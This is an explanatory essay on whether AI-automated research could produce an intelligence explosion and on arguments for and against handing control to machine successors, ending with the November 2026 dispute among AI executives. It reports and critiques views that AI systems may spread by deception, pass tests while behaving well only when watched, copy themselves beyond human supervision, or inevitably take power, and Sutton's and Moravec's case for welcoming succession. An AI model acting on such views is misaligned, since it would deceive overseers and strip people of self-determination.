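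METR's tasks are unlike much real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score them all, that few penalise mistakes, and that none involve other people or AI agents. He also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and too biased to give reliable times. These problems make it risky to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace a person for 12 hours. They would explain the growth in horizons only if they had become much worse over time.

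### A faster pace or a rising one

The time horizons fit a one-time change from one exponential rate to a faster one. The research organisation Epoch AI found something similar in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which compared four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models. Several upward-bending curves also fitted any single measure well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

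A total can also grow at an increasing rate while each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, and this effect ends once Anthropic makes up nearly all of it.

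The evidence up to December 2026 therefore supports a speed-up, probably about twofold at Anthropic and smaller across the industry, with AI as a likely main cause. It covers too short a period to show whether the pace is still rising. It also cannot show an explosion, because companies have kept adding people and chips, and the explosion hypothesis is about what would happen without those additions.

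### From returns to research to a tenfold pace

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues try to work out what would happen after AI research is fully automated. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their calculation starts from the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Fully automated research accelerates only if r is above 1.

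They take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared historical progress in three areas of AI with the growth of research labour, which they measured by counting the people who published papers in each area. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could be well below 1 in two of the three areas.

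Chan and colleagues then put the average values into the growth equation from semi-endogenous theory. These are 1.40 for λ, the effect of extra researchers, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The calculation has four steps:

- After full automation, software supplies all the research labour, so the percentage rate at which software improves is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39, where A is the quality of the software.
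- Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long as the last.
- A tenfold faster rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The rest get shorter, and the total is about 17 months.

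A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, which has not happened yet.

The answer is sensitive to r. The following table repeats the calculation with other values of r and keeps λ at 1.40.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.43 times | never, because progress slows |
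| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 0.85 times | 27 months |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.63 times | 11 months |

The model also has to fail soon after the point where Chan and colleagues stop it. With their numbers, software quality would become infinite after 19 months, two months after the pace had risen tenfold. They acknowledge that the equations break down as quality approaches infinity, and that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

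The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. In the standard theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens the wait from 17 months to 23, so this change alone does not overturn the result.

A high λ may, however, result from a problem that also affects r. Computing power grew rapidly while the number of researchers was growing, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. A calculation that attributes all such gains to researchers overestimates r. If growing computing power produced 28 per cent of the measured software progress, an r of 1.39 would fall to 1 and the acceleration would disappear.

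Correcting other errors would raise the estimate of r. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training phase or to the tools a model uses. They also treat a more capable model as equal to a larger number of ordinary ones, though many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant researcher.

### What could hold the loop back

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses none of those computers to serve customers.

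Automated researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu in which a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Nobody has published enough data to show how large useful experiments need to be.

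Training data is another possible limit. By 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably be growing too slowly to support even the current pace, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this with problems whose answers a computer can check, and much of AI research can also work this way. Biology is harder, since it may take weeks to learn that an experiment has failed.

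Some tasks may also be hard to automate. The evidence that an explosion could happen anyway is theoretical. In a model published by Davidson and colleagues in July 2026, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. The model can't be used to predict which tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long.

Ord's work on generation times makes training time the most pressing limit, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence about it. The longest training runs take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, and by the time progress is ten times faster, a doubling takes about two weeks. These figures are compatible because one new model can contain several doublings of improvement. But the calculation assumes that each small gain immediately speeds up the search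 for the next one, and a company cannot use a model it is still training. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, or they could shorten training, but how far either method can go is unknown.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. It changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

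### How strong the loop is today

The technology writer Ramez Naam has calculated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His figure and an r above 1 can both be right if his describes the loop as it is now. Chan and colleagues use r to describe a fully automated loop, in which doubling the quality of AI doubles the research workforce. The same doubling adds less while people still do much of the work.

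In a simple model, AI supplies a share s of effective research labour and people supply the rest, so a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises total research labour by s per cent. The strength of the loop is s multiplied by r, and it must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. With r at 1.39 and s at 10 per cent, the strength is 0.14, about a seventh of what is needed. Naam's range corresponds to a share of about 7 to 14 per cent, while AI would have to supply 72 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

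By METR's estimates, the loop already seems stronger than that. If the pace at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes about 40 per cent of the current pace. If we treat that as AI's share of research labour, the loop has a strength of 0.55 and would need to be a little under twice as strong. This is only a rough check, because part of the pace comes from growing computing power and because r itself might be below 1, in which case full automation would not be enough.

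Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. In practice, then, they disagree about how quickly AI's share of the work will rise and whether r will stay above 1 as it does. A loop that falls far short today could cross the threshold within a few years. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of largely autonomous work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months.

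### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to a collaborator that handles parts of a project, and then to a system that runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies.

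Company researchers know more about current systems, but they may be more likely to believe in the project they have joined. The sample was not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. One argued that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so a company would gain more by using such a model than by selling access to it. A startup founder replied that AI companies have to show investors growing revenue and can't afford to hold products back. This finding has since become more important,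 because METR's evidence from unreleased models shows that outsiders can miss part of an acceleration even when companies eventually release what they build.

Some forecasters have underestimated recent progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Chan and colleagues tentatively project from time horizons that AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. If the horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours in February 2026, doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, slightly sooner, in early 2028.

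Others expect faster change. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He writes that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

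These dates are judgements. Todd and Mowshowitz both rely on data from one company, so their forecasts do not independently confirm that an explosion is coming. If those data overstate the acceleration, or if the speed-up levels off, both forecasts will be too early.

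## Whether continuing evolution is a reason to welcome machine successors

Forecasts of fully automated research do not settle whether people should want machines to take over from them. Some prominent AI researchers think people should, and several cite the history of life as a reason.

### The case for succession

Hans Moravec has defended this view for decades. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pointed out that a person's genes survive in their children, but much of what the person learned is lost. Machines that could maintain, copy and improve themselves would pass culture directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He expected these "artificial progeny" to displace the human race but did not regard that as oblivion.

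In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) was not alarmed by the prospect because he thought of the machines as children built in our likeness and as humanity's best chance of a long-term future. He concluded that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought "tame" superintelligences might support humans in a comfortable retirement for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones that humans do not constrain. The comparison with children is imperfect because children usually outlive their parents without causing their deaths, whereas Moravec's machines would displace people by doing their work better and more cheaply.

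Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

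Patel accepted all four claims. The first describes today's politics, which people could change. The last is less certain than it looks because, as Chollet noted, exceptionally intelligent people do not have exceptional power. Laws protect everyone's property and votes.

Sutton also thinks people should feel good about succession. He regards it as a triumph of the long effort to understand the mind and as one of four great stages of the universe, the stage in which design replaces replication. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, whereas designers understand an artificial mind and can change it at will. His description does not yet fit the AI of 2026, because developers can explain only part of what happens inside their networks. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this next step with "courage, pride, and a sense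 of adventure".

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough, since nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. He wanted to give AI sound values first, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone accepts. He added that humanity's record is poor, that most people have little control over world affairs, and that change should be voluntary. The last point is hard to reconcile with his claim that the most intelligent systems will inevitably gain power, because people who object would then have no way to refuse.

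In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in the magazine Quillette, Robin Hanson counts AIs that human society produces as our descendants. He argues that values have always changed between generations, so even biological descendants might come to hold values that people today would dislike. In his view, much of the fear of AI is fear of this ordinary change, combined with suspicion of anything unlike ourselves.

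Hanson is right that nobody can expect their values to last forever. But human values have changed only within limits, because every generation has felt pain and nearly all have cared for their young. A machine might not share even these traits. A change that takes twenty generations also gives people time to notice mistakes, which a change within five years would not.

### The missing premise

The evolutionary argument for welcoming machine successors needs three premises:

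- Evolution has tended to produce greater intelligence.
- Machines more intelligent than humans would continue that trend.
- Whatever continues an evolutionary trend is good.

The evidence for the first claim is weak, and the second is true only in a broad sense of "evolution". Even if both were true, they would not imply anything about what people should welcome without the third. Few writers state the third claim openly, though Kurzweil comes close in his statement for Edge.

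In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. A fact about what has happened supports a conclusion about what should happen only if it is combined with a value judgement, which needs its own defence.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather and Darwin's best-known defender, applied this reasoning to evolution in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought people were confusing the "fittest" with the best. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral ones had too, and that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress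 by fighting the evolutionary process that produced it. In an essay he added the next year, he compared civilisation to a garden, which survives only while the gardener keeps out plants that would otherwise take over.

Julian Huxley lectured in the same series fifty years later and argued that evolutionary progress could guide ethics after all. But he had to decide which of evolution's many directions counted as progress, and he could not derive that decision from evolution itself.

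Parasites are a counterexample to the idea that continuing an evolutionary trend is good in itself. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives on crabs. Its larva swims freely and has limbs and a simple eye. A female larva settles on a crab and injects a few cells, which grow through the crab's body like roots. The adult has no limbs, eyes or gut. The crab stops breeding and tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. Natural selection produced this animal just as it produced the human brain, and its ancestors became simpler over many generations. If continuing that trend were good in itself, it would be good if *Sacculina* lost still more of its body and spread to more crabs.

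Someone who answers that only the trend towards intelligence matters is relying on the value of intelligence, and its evolutionary history adds no further reason to welcome machine successors. The same person would presumably not want human brains to shrink further, even if they have been shrinking since the Upper Palaeolithic.

Anyone who welcomes machine successors because evolution produced them would also have to welcome any parasites that evolved among them. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicted that such parasites would evolve in both hardware and software, and that many would begin as parts of larger beings. He thought Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" even for machines that redesign themselves, because no mind can foresee all the consequences of its choices.

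The gap between "is" and "ought" does not show that succession would be bad. It is equally a mistake to argue that humans should stay in charge because they evolved and machines did not.

### What machine minds would have to be like

Supporters of succession can repair the argument by leaving evolution out. They can say that intelligence or experience is valuable for its own sake, and that machines could have more of it than humans.

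The version based on intelligence alone is hard to accept. It implies that a universe of machines proving theorems would be wonderful even if none of them felt anything and nobody read the proofs. Some people believe that knowledge has value even without anyone to enjoy it, but most value intelligence mainly for what it lets someone do or experience.

The version based on experience is stronger, since many people already think that the welfare of a mind matters whatever it is made of. But its supporters would have to show that the machines are conscious and that their experiences are good, because a civilisation of suffering machines would be a disaster. They would also have to explain why the machines should replace people rather than live alongside them.

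Moravec tried to meet the first requirement. He expected robots to learn by simulating the world, their owners and themselves, and believed this awareness would develop into consciousness comparable to that of humans. In his example, a household robot is asked why there are candles on the table, consults its simulation, and replies that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. This answer would show that the robot has a model of itself, but not that it feels anything when it pleases someone. Today's language models are even harder to judge by their answers, because they learned from people's descriptions of their own feelings and can produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Nobody has a test that would satisfy both Moravec and doubters such as Pearce.

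Even if machines have rich inner lives, that does not mean humans should disappear. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider machines that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. They argue that giving such minds 99.99 per cent of resources and leaving humans the rest would produce almost as much total well-being as giving the machines everything. It might also be very good for humans, because an economy run by digital minds could be so large that 0.01 per cent of it would make everyone rich. Valuing experience for its own sake is therefore only a weak reason to let machines displace people, even though it is a reason to create happy machines.

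If machines are conscious, controlling them raises a moral problem. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Moravec had fewer qualms in 1994, reasoning that people have to force a human into slavery but could build a robot to enjoy the role. Some people would find that more disturbing, because the robot could never object. Sutton's concern is a good argument for treating conscious machines decently, but decent treatment does not require giving them power over people.

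### What competition could take away

The repaired argument assumes that the successors will keep whatever makes minds valuable. Nick Bostrom doubted this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he gave two examples of how competition could remove it.

In the first, people have copied their minds into computers or built artificial minds of a similar kind. Such minds could hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do each job better, much as companies outsource their accounts. A mind that refused would fall behind. After enough replacements, the modules might still form a highly productive society in which nobody was conscious, which Bostrom later compared, in *Superintelligence*, to a Disneyland without children.

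The second example could happen even if minds stayed conscious. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, games and conversation. One theory is that these evolved partly as displays, which show potential mates and allies that a person has abilities to spare. The displays work because such abilities are hard to observe directly. Minds that could inspect one another's abilities or publish reliable test results would not need these displays. Bostrom called agents who value such activities "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, and he feared that agents who did nothing but compete would replace them.

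Much depends on the speed of growth. Suppose 99 per cent of minds spend a tenth of their new output on pleasures that bring no advantage, and the other 1 per cent reinvest all of theirs.

| Growth of those who reinvest everything | Growth of those who spend a tenth on pleasure | Time until the two groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 2.7 per cent a year | about 1,600 years |
| 100 per cent a year | 90 per cent a year | about 90 years |

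At today's growth rates, a society could enjoy itself for centuries before it had to worry, but after an intelligence explosion it might have only decades.

The calculation assumes that pleasure brings no advantage. Play may help a mind discover things, and efficient general thinking might require consciousness. Bostrom argues that people should not count on either. Evolution produced consciousness and play because they helped in past conditions or were by-products of something that did, and it could remove them when conditions change.

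He thought the only lasting protection would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dominant AI or a set of rules that everyone enforces. It could tax pure competitors, or limit how fast they multiply, so that other kinds of life survive, but it would have to be stable and have no rivals outside its control. People would not need it straight away, but they would need it before the competitors became too powerful to restrain.

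Sutton, by contrast, opposes centralised control based on fear and hopes for decentralised cooperation between people and AIs. A singleton would indeed be dangerous, because nobody could escape it if it were oppressive. But decentralisation does not answer Bostrom's worry, because the competitors he describes can follow every rule, harm nobody and still crowd out everyone else.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

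Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, sees a danger that could arrive sooner. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies that give their systems more freedom may outcompete more careful ones, and systems that are good at getting themselves used and copied, even by deception, will become more common. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish feelings.

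Natural selection has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks expects its usual causes to work badly between AIs and people. Animals help relatives because they share many genes, but AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble humans. Animals also exchange favours, but humans might soon have little to offer AIs in return.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced and favoured tame ones. Developers and customers likewise choose which AI systems to keep, and most want helpful ones. Even a ruthless market would then select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision.

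This reply is convincing as long as people do the selecting and can see what they are selecting for. A dog can't pretend to be tame for years, but a system that behaves well only during tests would still pass them. Moravec's 1994 essay describes how AI might go feral through ordinary business decisions. He imagined automated companies, with human law built into their software, setting up research divisions in space. If the parent company failed, its divisions would have no human customers or voters to answer to, and their built-in laws would matter less and less as they redesigned themselves.

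### Keeping humans in charge, or becoming the successors

One can argue for keeping humans in charge without believing that humans are better than machines. As long as nobody knows whether machines are conscious or what they will want, people have reason to keep control, because they can still hand it over later but may never get it back once they do. During the wait, people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, but machines could provide most of that benefit without being put in charge of government.

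Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects even to successful AI rule. She argues that optimistic visions of the future also leave people little room to decide their own affairs. On this view, people lose much of that freedom even under a benevolent ruler who gives them everything they want.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a different reason in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that humans should stay in control because they built civilisation, a position he called "human chauvinism". The Salient also favours human control, but it objects that he did not explain what makes human life worth protecting, an objection that resembles Huxley's. Having built something does not by itself settle who should run it in future, and a machine civilisation could one day make the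 same claim. Self-determination is a more secure argument because it concerns living people's right to govern themselves.

Vernor Vinge hoped to avoid the choice between humans and machines. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become "their own successors". Their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice, and they would treat people who stayed unaltered kindly. Even so, he thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that grew enough might have no sympathy left for the person it had once been. If minds could also merge and copy parts of themselves, he thought the new era would be too different to judge by the usual ideas of good and evil.

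Moravec proposed a compromise. People on Earth could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up legal standing as a human, including the rights to vote and to live on Earth, and would receive enough money to start a home in space. This would let people become their own successors without forcing others to join them. The compromise would work only if the humans who stayed could enforce it against far more capable beings.

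### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the question became a public argument between AI companies. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had started it with a lecture, which he adapted into an essay that month. He says many people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that humans will lose their primacy. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that they hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

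OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay presenting its author's personal views, describes how humans could lose control without anyone planning it. Its example is a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and invest the money better than people can. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve machines more than people. The competitors Bostrom describes would win in much the same way.

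Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

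Other leaders had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer at the price of their agency. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, but he also supports linking brains to computers so that people can keep up.

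Amodei replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and described turning over governance to AI as "a terrible idea". Defenders of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination, and he thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He expects that letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a drug, will save many lives, but he wants limits where it could destroy jobs too quickly or let AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

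Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it may not be enough. In Ball's example, every decision the company hands to AI is a task, yet the owners end up with no real control. Amodei did not say where he would draw the line, and his post did not address the February remark. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writing, together with more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, makes it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

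OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a more specific rule, which would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would apply even if its makers succeed in giving it good values, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. They could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The rule would work only if every leading developer followed it, and perplexity is an indirect measure of how hard a model is to control.

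None of these executives argued that people should step aside because machines continue evolution. They disagreed about how much to delegate and whom to trust. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks they have all avoided the hardest problem. He writes that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, but that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last.
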